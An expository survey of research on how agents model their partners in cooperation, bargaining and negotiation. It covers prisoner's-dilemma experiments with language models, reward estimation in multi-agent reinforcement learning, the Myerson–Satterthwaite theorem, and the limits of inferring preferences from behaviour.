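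*A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes a program, PREDICTOR, that came first in its tournament without a built-in tendency to be nice. It offers to cooperate because this can earn it more points in the long run, even if it loses points in the current round. If the payoffs made mutual cooperation bad overall, it would not start cooperating. An agent that can predict therefore doesn't have to care about its partner to cooperate, provided it expects to gain from cooperating and plans far enough ahead to take that gain into account.

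People don't always make this calculation well, even when there are no motives to read. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told participants that they were playing a computer that would cooperate until they defected once and then defect forever. Only 1–3% always chose as rational choice theory predicts, and 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time.

#### How deep should a model of the partner go?

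In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) studied how many layers of "I think that you think" are worth having. Their level-0 agent learns how often its partner picks each option. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0 and tries to work out what the partner has learned. A level-2 agent has to work out whether its partner is at level 0 or level 1, and so on up to level 4.

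These agents played two games repeatedly. In hide and seek, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. Agents with more depth did better, and level-4 agents eventually took over in simulated evolution. In battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. When games lasted 512 rounds, evolution settled on a mix of about one third level-1 agents and two thirds level-2 agents.

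Two agents at level 0, or two at level 1, coordinate badly because they make the same adjustments at the same time. A pair at different levels does much better. Two level-2 agents also manage to coordinate, because one comes to believe that its partner is at level 0 and the other that its partner is at level 1. Both beliefs are wrong, but they make the agents behave like a pair at different levels. Agents above level 2 do no better in this game.

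Shallow models were therefore enough for coordination, although evolution still eliminated level 0. But the game that Devaine and colleagues call cooperative is battle of the sexes, in which a player gains nothing by defecting on a partner who has made the agreed choice. They report that in the prisoner's dilemma their agents choose the selfish action at every level, so thinking more deeply about the partner does not by itself give these agents a reason to help it.

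### Language models that defect

Capable language models also often fail to cooperate when told to pursue their own interests. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. When each game was played only once, the five more recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The models that defected were following their instructions, and cooperating would have lost them points, so their behavior differs from withholding help that they could give without losing anything.

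Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** The models play the same partners again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** They change partners every round but see how the new partner behaved before. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** Each model can let a mediator act for it. The mediator might cooperate if everyone has delegated to it and defect otherwise.
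- **Contracts:** The models can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which more successful models gradually replace less successful ones.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
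| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

An agent needs to learn little about its partner under the two most effective arrangements. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give the cooperator 2. Cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other player does. A self-interested model that understands the contract should cooperate even if it knows nothing about its partner's motives.

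Reputation requires more interpretation. To judge whether a stranger's past defection was greed or justified retaliation, a model has to know whom the stranger was playing against. The Bayesian Reciprocator uses this kind of evidence, but when the language models received it, they cooperated slightly less. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly, so the problem may be how they use the information rather than the information itself.

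Other experiments show that models don't always defect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated more than people did, and they responded differently to changing partners. Qwen always cooperated, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. High rates of cooperation are not evidence of reciprocity, because a model can cooperate with everyone without distinguishing one partner from another.

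A single fact about the partner can also change a model's choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports tests in which nine models learned how similar the other player was to them. Six of them always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Self-interest could explain this. If the other player makes the same choice as the model with probability $s$, then with CoopEval's payoffs the model can expect $2s$ points from cooperating and $s+3(1-s)$ from defecting, so cooperating is better when $s$ is above 0.75. This reasoning requires an estimate of how closely the other player's choices match the model's own, but not a belief that the other player cares about the model.

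## What if the other agent's payoffs are private?

The Bayesian Reciprocator has to infer how much another player cares about it, but it knows what every action is worth to that player. Most learning agents with social preferences have had the same advantage, because their designers gave them access to the other agents' rewards. Real agents rarely have this information. A driver who lets another car into the queue can see that it got in, but not whether the other driver was late for a flight or in no hurry.

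### Preferences that depend on other agents' rewards

Researchers have borrowed several social preferences from economics and psychology. One is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal results. If $x_j$ is the reward that agent $j$ has collected recently and there are $N$ agents, agent $i$ adds this term to its own reward:

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,\,0)\;-\;\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,\,0).$$

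The weight $\alpha$ penalizes being behind others, and $\beta$ penalizes being ahead. According to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), agents that dislike being ahead can sustain cooperation without punishing anyone, but only if there are enough of them. Agents that dislike being behind can sustain cooperation even in small numbers, because they punish defectors.

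*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) instead gave learning agents a social value orientation, a target for how reward should be divided between the agent and everyone else, ranging from selfish to altruistic. Agents trained in groups with mixed orientations developed better and more general policies than those from uniform groups. A simpler, benevolent preference adds a share of the others' average reward to the agent's own. All three preferences require the agent to know what the others have earned.

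### Estimating another agent's reward from one's own

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, replace these numbers with an estimate. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies the prediction to what happens to others. Let $o$ be what an agent observes, $a$ what it does and $o'$ what it observes next. Agent $i$ trains a function $f_i$ so that $f_i(o_i,a_i,o_i')$ comes close to its own reward $r_i$. Its estimate of agent $j$'s reward is then

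$$\hat r_{ij}=f_i(o_j,a_j,o_j').$$

Agent $i$ estimates agent $j$'s reward as the reward it would expect in $j$'s place. If agent $i$ has earned a point by eating an apple, it assumes that any other agent that eats one also earns a point. During training, the program keeps replaying moments when the agent received a reward, because an agent that only did unrewarded work would otherwise forget how much an apple is worth.

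Mohamed and colleagues tried two ways of using the estimates:

- **In the reward:** The agent computes an ordinary social preference from the estimates and adds it to its own reward.
- **In the policy update:** The agent's reward stays the same, but the estimates affect which actions training reinforces. The training algorithm, PPO, then counts how things went for the agent itself and also how they went for the others, judged by the agent's own reward model and expectations.

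When an agent's reward includes its estimates of the other agent's payoffs, it can also add a look-ahead, which is what it would expect to earn from the other agent's position. Without the look-ahead, an agent that has just cleaned a river appears to be doing badly, even though apples are about to grow for it.

During training, each agent still gets a record of everything the others observe and do. No driver knows that much about another, so the method removes only one of the unrealistic advantages.

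#### Three dilemmas

Mohamed and colleagues tested the agents in three games.

- **Escape Room:** There are five agents, and at least three must pull a lever at the same moment to open a door. Pulling costs 1 point, and each agent at the open door gets 10. The best possible total is 17.
- **Clean Up:** Five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if waste fills the river, and cleaning it earns nothing.
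- **Commons Harvest:** Seven agents eat apples that regrow only if there are others nearby, so eating the last ones in a patch destroys it. An agent can also fire a beam, which costs it 1 point and the agent it hits 50.

The table shows the group's total reward and, for two of the games, what the poorest agent earned. The benevolent agents use the estimates in the policy update, and the inequity-averse agents use them in the reward, with the look-ahead.

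| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Poorest in Clean Up | Commons Harvest | Poorest in Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

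Agents that never see each other's rewards can evidently learn to cooperate. In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of each other's rewards than with the true rewards, and they shared the apples and the cleaning fairly evenly. But only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their total, so their advantage probably comes from the look-ahead rather than the estimates.

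The method falls short in Commons Harvest, where the best agents with estimated rewards collected 416 points, while benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657 and agents with a social value orientation collected 744. Mohamed and colleagues think the estimates are weakest in this game because the reward model relies on image features that weren't trained to recognize rewards, and because the beam's large penalty dominates what the model learns. But true rewards did not make every agent better off. One benevolent agent took about 560 of the 657 points, and inequity-averse agents did disastrously in some runs because those that were behind fired at those that were ahead.

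The poorest agent's highest score, 31 points, was in a control group whose members ignored each other and only gave extra weight to their own reward. A fairly equal result in this game is therefore not evidence that the agents care about each other.

#### When the estimates are not the problem

Mohamed and colleagues also limited each agent's view to the 15 by 15 squares around it. In Clean Up, the benevolent agents that estimated each other's rewards did as well as before, but the inequity-averse ones earned nothing unless they had a memory, even though their estimates were still almost perfect. The look-ahead failed because it now had to evaluate positions from unfamiliar views, and this failure hurt agents that saw the true rewards just as much.

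In Escape Room, the same agents ended up pulling the lever in every episode. To spread the work, the researchers had each agent keep a ledger of everyone's estimated earnings and reduced the agent's credit for its own gains when it was ahead. The agents then shared the job, but the group lost about a quarter of the possible reward. Each of the five pulled the lever at the start of an episode about 35% of the time, apparently independently of the others, so exactly three pulled together only 18% of the time. Replacing the private ledgers with a single accurate one hardly helped, because the agents already had good enough information about who had pulled the lever in the past but had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

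### When the other agent has different tastes

The estimate equals the other agent's reward only if both agents value the same things equally. To test what happens when they don't, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points instead of 1 for two of the five agents in Clean Up. The groups with estimates still divided the reward more evenly than those with true rewards. For example, the poorest benevolent agent earned 101 points with estimates and 1 with true rewards.

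This test can't show whether projecting one's own tastes does harm, because no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when its members could see the true rewards. The agents that estimated those rewards lacked information that the others had but did not use.

The other agent's private payoffs matter in some simple cases. Suppose Alice can make Bob a drink. She loses 1 point if she does, and she values his points as much as her own.

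| Drink | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3 | −1 |
| Tea | 1 | 3 |

Alice's reward model comes from her own experience, so it predicts that coffee is worth 3 to Bob. She makes him coffee and expects a joint gain of 2, but they each lose a point. Tea would have produced the gain she expected, and doing nothing would have been better than coffee.

More observation of the same kind won't correct her estimate. If Bob pours himself a cup of tea, her model records a drink worth 1 to him. Because the model evaluates what happens to Bob without taking his choices into account, her estimate varies with his situation but not with his tastes.

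Inferring Bob's tastes from his choices would fix this. Suppose Alice thinks that 80% of people share her tastes and the rest have Bob's, and that people pick the drink they prefer 90% of the time. After seeing Bob choose tea once, she should lower the probability that he shares her tastes from 0.8 to 0.31. Tea is then worth about 2.4 to him on average and coffee about 0.2, so she should make tea. Mohamed and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which an agent starts from its own reward model and corrects it by watching others.

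### Why not just ask?

Alice could also ask Bob what he would like. In a team game, a partner has no reason to lie about its goal to a helper that believes it. Suppose the helper takes the best action $a^*(\theta')$ for whatever goal $\theta'$ the partner reports. If the true goal is $\theta$, then

$$R(a^*(\theta);\theta)\;\ge\;R(a^*(\theta');\theta),$$

because $a^*(\theta)$ is by definition the best action for $\theta$. Both players receive $R$, so a lie can only cost them reward. They may still use signals that aren't literally true, as the human did who made one paperclip and one staple despite slightly preferring paperclips, but such signals benefit both.

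Bob's and Alice's interests differ slightly, because only she has to make the drink. He has no reason to lie about whether he prefers tea or coffee. But if he would get only half a point from a cup of tea, Alice would rather not make it, so he gains by telling her that he is desperate for one. An agent that cares about others and believes what they say gives them a reason to exaggerate.

#### Haggling over a bicycle

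Now suppose Alice and Bob are self-interested and Alice has a bicycle to sell. It is worth $c$ to her and $v$ to Bob. Each knows their own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They each write down a price at the same time. If Bob's price is at least as high as Alice's, he buys the bicycle at the average of the two.

If Alice honestly writes down $c$ and Bob writes down $b$, he gets the bicycle whenever $c\le b$. His expected gain is

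$$\int_0^b\Big(v-\frac{b+c}{2}\Big)\,dc \;=\; vb-\tfrac34 b^2,$$

which is largest at $b=\tfrac23 v$. If the bicycle is worth 0.9 to him, bidding 0.9 gains him about 0.20 on average and bidding 0.6 gains him 0.27. The lower bid sometimes loses him a bicycle that he would gladly have paid for, but it saves him more on the others. Alice has the same reason to ask for too much.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss an equilibrium of this game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had found earlier. Alice asks for $\tfrac23c+\tfrac14$ and Bob bids $\tfrac23v+\tfrac1{12}$, and neither can do better given what the other does. We can check this for Bob. Alice's price is equally likely to be anywhere between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac{11}{12}$, and setting the derivative of his expected gain to zero gives $v+\tfrac18-\tfrac32b=0$, so $b=\tfrac23v+\tfrac1{12}$.

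With these prices, Bob gets the bicycle only if

$$v-c\ge\tfrac14.$$

They miss every deal in which the bicycle is worth more to Bob than to Alice, but by less than a quarter. The difference $d=v-c$ has density $1-d$ for $d$ between 0 and 1, so the share of the possible gains that they capture is

$$\frac{\int_{1/4}^{1}d(1-d)\,dd}{\int_{0}^{1}d(1-d)\,dd}=\frac{9/64}{1/6}=\frac{27}{32}\approx 84\%.$$

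They lose seven out of every sixteen worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones.

#### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Different rules for bargaining can't solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules can meet all of these conditions at once:

- The item changes hands exactly when it is worth more to the buyer.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.
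- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly, if the other does too.

If no honest rules can reach the right result, rules that let people haggle and bluff can't either, because any such game has an honest equivalent. The two sides could tell a trusted program their true values and have it bluff for them exactly as they would have done themselves. Neither would gain by lying to the program, because that would amount to using a worse strategy in the original game.

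Suppose the rules for selling the bicycle always produce a sale when $v>c$. If the bicycle is worth $v$ to Bob, he gets it with probability $v$. If it were worth slightly more to him, $v+\varepsilon$, he could still claim that it was worth $v$. He would get it just as often for the same payment and gain an extra $\varepsilon$ each time he got it. To keep him honest, the rules must therefore let his expected gain rise with $v$ at a rate equal to his chance of getting the bicycle. His expected gain is then at least $\tfrac12v^2$, which averages $\tfrac16$. By the same argument, Alice must gain at least $\tfrac16$ on average. Together they need at least $\tfrac13$, but the trade creates only $\tfrac16$ on average, so an outsider would have to supply at least $\tfrac16$.

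Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved that, when both values are uniform between 0 and 1, no voluntary, unsubsidized bargaining game has an equilibrium with higher expected gains than the one above. The next table compares that equilibrium with two alternatives.

| Arrangement | When the bicycle is sold | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Split the difference, in equilibrium | $v-c\ge\tfrac14$ | 84% |
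| Fixed price of ½, which either may refuse | $c\le\tfrac12\le v$ | 75% |
| Broker who maximizes profit | $v-c\ge\tfrac12$ | 50%, including the broker's profit |

In equilibrium, Bob knows Alice's goal and exactly how she sets her price for every possible $c$, but he still loses good deals because she has no way to convince him of her value. With the fixed price, neither has to know anything about the other, and neither benefits from lying because their answers can't affect the price. They still get most of the gains, as long as whoever sets the price knows roughly what bicycles are worth.

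The theorem applies only when the ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range is possible. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, point out that a price set from outside also removes the impossibility if the aim is only to make every trade that both sides would accept at that price, but they prove that the impossibility returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that when each side owns one of two assets that are worth more together, the gain from completing the pair can overcome the impossibility.

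### Negotiating when goals are hidden

Most negotiations involve more than price, and each offer reveals something about what the person making it wants. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) studied how much agents gain by reasoning about what offers reveal in *Negotiating with other minds*. Their agents play Colored Trails on a board of 25 coloured squares. Two players start in the middle, each with four coloured chips and a secret goal, which is one of the 12 squares at least three steps away. To step onto a square, a player must hand in a chip of its colour. Players earn 100 points for each step towards their goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Before moving, they take turns proposing trades until one of them accepts or walks away, and both lose a point for each round.

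The agents differ in how deeply they reason about their partner:

| Level | What the agent considers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Which kinds of offers its partner tends to accept |
| 1 | Also which goal would explain its partner's offers |
| 2 | Also what its own offers reveal about its own goal |

A level-1 agent rules out any goal that would make its partner's offer a bad deal for the partner. It considers a goal unlikely if the partner could have asked for something much better. A level-2 agent can exploit this reasoning when it chooses an offer. In one example, it can choose between an offer that rules out five possible goals and one that rules out only two. It can help its partner find a trade that suits them both or mislead its partner about which chips it needs, depending on which it expects will earn it more.

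#### Who gains from deeper reasoning

Two level-0 agents can do very well, gaining over 400 points between them in about four rounds. But each does better by conceding more slowly than the other, and if neither concedes, they never reach a deal. De Weerd and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and argue that natural selection would make such agents more stubborn until negotiation broke down.

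A level-1 agent prevents the breakdown because it understands its partner's goal and looks for offers that suit it. However, a stubborn level-0 partner then takes most of the gains.

Level-2 agents usually earn more than level-1 partners, even when they misjudge how quickly those partners learn. Against a level-0 partner, they do no better than level-1 agents, because a level-0 partner never considers what the other agent's offers reveal. Two level-2 agents split the gains fairly evenly, and the degree of flexibility best for each is also best for the pair. They cooperate even though they are purely selfish. But their best joint result is below that of two level-0 agents, partly because they spend rounds on offers they expect their partner to reject.

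The researchers also had 27 students play eight games against each kind of agent. The students scored about 60 points more than the level-0 agent and 50 fewer than the level-1 agent, but their scores did not differ significantly from the level-2 agent's. Nobody told them that the agents reasoned differently, but they made offers more like a level-2 agent's when they played against one. The level-1 agent's poor results against stubborn programs evidently don't carry over to people.

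#### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij varied how predictable the game was. Two agents each make one offer to a third, who accepts the better one or neither. The experiment helps explain when reasoning about a partner is useful, but it doesn't test private preferences, because all the agents can see each other's goals.

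When the board, chips and goals stayed the same for 1,000 practice games, reasoning about others made little difference to the bidders' gains. Against a level-0 competitor, a level-0 agent gained 14.8 points and a level-1 agent gained 16.8. The third player benefited most, as its average gain rose from 21.4 points with two level-0 bidders to 28.1 with two level-2 bidders, because the bidders anticipated and outbid each other's offers. The bidders' own gains fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4.

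When everything changed from game to game, level-0 agents gained nothing, while agents that considered the others' goals could still negotiate. But these level-0 agents learned separately for every combination of board, chips and goal, and almost never saw the same combination twice. The level-0 agents in the 2015 study instead grouped offers by how many chips each side would give up, and could make good deals on boards they had never seen.

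## When is a wrong model of the partner worse than none?

When Alice made Bob the coffee she would have liked herself, they were both worse off than if she had done nothing. A model of the partner gives an agent a reason to act, and if the model is wrong, acting on it can do more harm than doing nothing.

Suppose a helper earns 1 if it guesses right about its partner, loses $c$ if it guesses wrong and earns nothing if it does nothing. If its guesses are right with probability $a$, it earns $a-(1-a)c$ on average, which is positive only if

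$$a>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

This is the break-even accuracy. For opening a door in the corridor, it is 0.5 when $c=1$ and 0.67 when $c=2$. But the helper can also clear the corridor for a guaranteed payoff of 0.3. Opening a door beats that only if $a>(c+0.3)/(c+1)$, so the required accuracy rises to 0.65 when $c=1$ and 0.77 when $c=2$.

If a helper knows how often its model is right, the model can't hurt, because the helper can clear the corridor whenever its accuracy is below the threshold. A model does harm when the helper overestimates its accuracy. With $c=2$, a helper that thinks it is right 90% of the time but is right only 60% will open doors and lose 0.2 on average, when it could have gained 0.3 by clearing the corridor.

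People make this mistake too. In the board game Diplomacy, players correctly judged whether a message they received was a lie 91.4% of the time. They would have been right 94.9% of the time if they had trusted every message. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) calculate from these judgements that acting on such suspicions is worthwhile only if believing one lie does more harm than making six false accusations.

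### How the bar moves with the cost

Beaumaster and Schrater's main experiments use three simulated team tasks. In each, agents act on beliefs about hidden properties of their teammates, and the researchers corrupt those beliefs to a chosen accuracy. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the team's performance without beliefs and 1 is its performance with true ones.

| Task | What the beliefs are about | Cost of a wrong action, from lowest to highest | Break-even accuracy |
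|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning 12 workers to tasks | Which of ten rules each worker follows | A wasted round, up to losing the worker for several rounds | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Foraging in groups | Each agent's skill level | No extra penalty for a failed attempt, up to a penalty of 1 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Four-player Hanabi | Which of two hint conventions each teammate uses | One of five lives, up to the only life | 0.62 to 0.85 |

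In Hanabi, one convention uses a colour hint to mean "play the newest of these cards" and a number hint to mean "keep these". The other convention reverses the two. A team without beliefs gives only hints that are safe under both.

In the first task, the break-even accuracy is high, at 0.66, even when a wrong assignment only wastes a round. By the formula, a wrong assignment therefore does about 1.9 times as much harm as a right one does good. This is because the workers choose fairly good tasks by themselves, so a wrong assignment takes them away from useful work. In a version where the workers stayed idle until somebody assigned them a task, assigning them was no worse than leaving them alone, however low the accuracy, because a wrong assignment didn't interrupt any useful work.

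The kind of error also matters. A coordinator that underestimates the foragers' skill sends too many of them to each piece of food. This wastes effort, but the group never fails, so the break-even accuracy for these errors stays at 0.70 however large the penalty for failure.

### Errors that come together

An agent usually has several beliefs about its teammates, and a single misleading observation can make more than one of them wrong. Suppose a team relies on two beliefs, each right 80% of the time.

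| | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| The team fails if either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |
| The team fails only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |

Accuracy is the same in all four cases. In the top row, one wrong belief is enough to cause all the harm, so it is better if the errors coincide. In the bottom row, either belief can make up for an error in the other, so errors do harm only when they coincide.

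Hanabi mostly resembles the bottom row, because a team tends to lose a player's important cards only when no teammate reads that player correctly. With five lives and beliefs that were right 65% of the time, acting on the beliefs gained 0.09 if the errors were independent and lost 0.24 if all observers made the same errors. Beaumaster and Schrater prove that if wrong beliefs interact, and acting on them does harm when all of them are wrong, no rule based on accuracy alone can give the right answer for every system.

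When real programs supplied the beliefs in place of the corrupted ones, accuracy above the bar was neither necessary nor sufficient for the beliefs to help. Seven trained classifiers identified the workers' rules only 42–53% of the time, well below the bar. Acting on their guesses still helped in 33 of 35 tests, because fewer than 0.4% of their errors were of the harmful kind. In Hanabi, a Bayesian program inferred each player's convention from public play, so all the observers shared its mistakes. In two settings its accuracy was above the bar, but the team did worse with its beliefs than with none.

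#### Copies of a language model

Beaumaster and Schrater then asked five language models to infer the players' conventions from the first two rounds of 250 Hanabi games. They treated separate answers from one model as separate observers. The table compares the least and most accurate models on players who had already received a hint, which was the only evidence about a player's convention.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
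|---|---|---|
| One copy misreads a player | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies misread the player | 16% | 9% |
| The same, if their errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| If one copy is wrong, three others are wrong too | 41% | 78% |

The better model makes about a third as many errors as the weaker one, but three copies of it still fail together more than half as often as three copies of the weaker model. Most of its errors are ones that every copy makes, so asking three copies is hardly better than asking one. Most of this overlap occurs because some players are hard to read. Combining four different Claude models reduced joint misreadings to 7.5%, although the models were individually less accurate than Opus 5.5. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for 13 times as long did not make it more accurate.

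#### Deciding whether to act

To decide whether a team should act on a program's beliefs, Beaumaster and Schrater propose the estimate

$$\hat B=b_0+\sum_u q_u c_u+\sum_{u<v}\Pr(u\text{ and }v\text{ both wrong})\,I_{uv}.$$

Here $b_0$ is the benefit if every belief is right, $q_u$ is the probability that belief $u$ is wrong, and $c_u$ is the change in benefit if only $u$ is wrong. $I_{uv}$ is the extra change if $u$ and $v$ are both wrong. In the bottom row of the two-belief example, $c_u=0$ and $I_{uv}=-1$, so the loss is the probability that both are wrong. In the top row, $c_u=-1$ and $I_{uv}=+1$, so the loss is $0.2+0.2-0.04=0.36$ if the errors are independent.

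The team should act if $\hat B$ is positive. In tests on the language models' beliefs, this rule never allowed action in a case where acting did significant harm, whereas an accuracy threshold allowed it in about three such cases per test. The rule ignores interactions among three or more beliefs, and it needs a simulator in which one can plant wrong beliefs and measure the harm they cause.

A simpler precaution also worked well in Hanabi. Players acted on their beliefs only for teammates they had evidence about, and gave the others only hints that were safe under both conventions. This beat having no beliefs in all 30 settings tested. After one round of watching, it gained 0.30, while acting on every belief lost between 0.18 and 0.74.

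The researchers registered 73 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 48 held, 3 held in part, 21 failed and one went unscored. The predictions that held include that break-even accuracy rises with cost in all three tasks and that shared errors do harm in Hanabi when the team has two or more lives. One that failed was that shared errors would help on balance when the team has only one life. Sharing errors did reduce the number of separate misreadings that could end the game, but this only offset the loss of backup. The hidden facts in all three tasks have a known right answer, which a person's goals and beliefs often lack.

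### Assuming the wrong kind of rationality

A helper can also be wrong about how its partner's actions reflect what the partner wants. In the corridor with $c=1$, suppose the helper assumes its partner steps the right way 80% of the time. It then opens A after a step towards A and otherwise clears the corridor. If the partner really steps the right way with probability $q$, the helper earns $0.88q-0.09$ on average. A helper that ignores the step and always opens A earns 0.4, which is more when $q$ is below about 0.56.

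| The partner | $q$ | Helper that assumes 80% | Helper that ignores the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as assumed | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Is less reliable | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Wanders at random | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Has the doors mixed up | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

The model helps as long as $q$ is above about 0.56, so it can be quite wrong about the partner's reliability and still help. It does serious damage only when the partner's errors are systematic. A helper that knew the partner had mixed up the doors would earn 0.61 again, because the steps would then be as informative as a sensible partner's.

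When a helper looks for hints that aren't there, it can also do worse than if it had ignored its partner, as the pragmatic helper did in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied systematic errors using simulated people, because a real person's true reward function isn't available to check inferences against. The simulated people were short-sighted, over-optimistic, loss-averse or biased in other ways. A program that inferred their rewards using the standard assumption of noisy rationality could do worse than if it had learned nothing and kept its initial probabilities. In many cases, it did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength.

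When the program had the correct model, most kinds of bias made people's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever they cared about, so their driving revealed almost nothing. Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them removed about half of the program's uncertainty about their preferences.

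A partner who makes no mistakes can still mislead a helper. Several routes to a goal may be equally short, and the partner may always prefer the same one. *GRAIL* (2026) reports a test with two goals in which a method that treats all the shortest routes alike could not reliably tell the goals apart. Methods that had learned the travellers' habits identified the goal every time.

### Preferences or errors?

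Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone doesn't let a helper separate what its partner wants from how its partner goes wrong. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and an observer sees only that policy.

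Suppose a partner always walks to door A. It may want A and be competent. It may want B but reliably choose the wrong door. Or it may want nothing and walk to A out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, but the helper should open A in the first case and B in the second, and in the third it doesn't matter. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, every reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce that behaviour.

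Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Given a program for the person's policy, a few extra lines are enough for each of these explanations:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner outputs the policy whatever the reward.
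- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what they do, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic explanation has to be longer because it must specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods. A realistic explanation would have to include the size of that influence and the reason it was larger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in a realistic explanation also gives a second explanation that is about as simple and fits just as well.

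The proof covers the short explanations and the reversed one, for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments.

#### Replies

Armstrong and Mindermann show that measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three explanations above, but not an explanation that uses one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest.

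Looking inside the person is more promising. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better than his. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confident manner that his cards are probably better. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we could see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner. But we would have to know what the program's variables stand for, which is a hard problem when the program is a brain. Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the difficulty, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and it also fits someone who always says the opposite of what she wants.

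People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have derived these from observation alone. A helper needs such assumptions too. The helper in the corridor assumed that its partner wanted one of the doors and usually walked towards the one it wanted. The argument therefore leaves goal inference possible, but part of the partner model has to come from somewhere other than the partner's behaviour.

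A helper can infer a person's limitations from their actions if it makes the right assumptions about those limitations. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who had to look at an object, remember it and then walk to the matching end of a maze. Their memories faded at different rates, so some acted sensibly on false beliefs. The program was given a general model of how memories fade, but not the rate for a particular person. It kept a large set of hypothetical people with different rates and memories, and gave more weight to those that best predicted the simulated person's next action. It found the right rate in fewer than 100 steps. With this information, an assistant can choose between giving the person a small reminder and giving direct instructions. However, the simulated people forgot in the way the program assumed, and real people may not.

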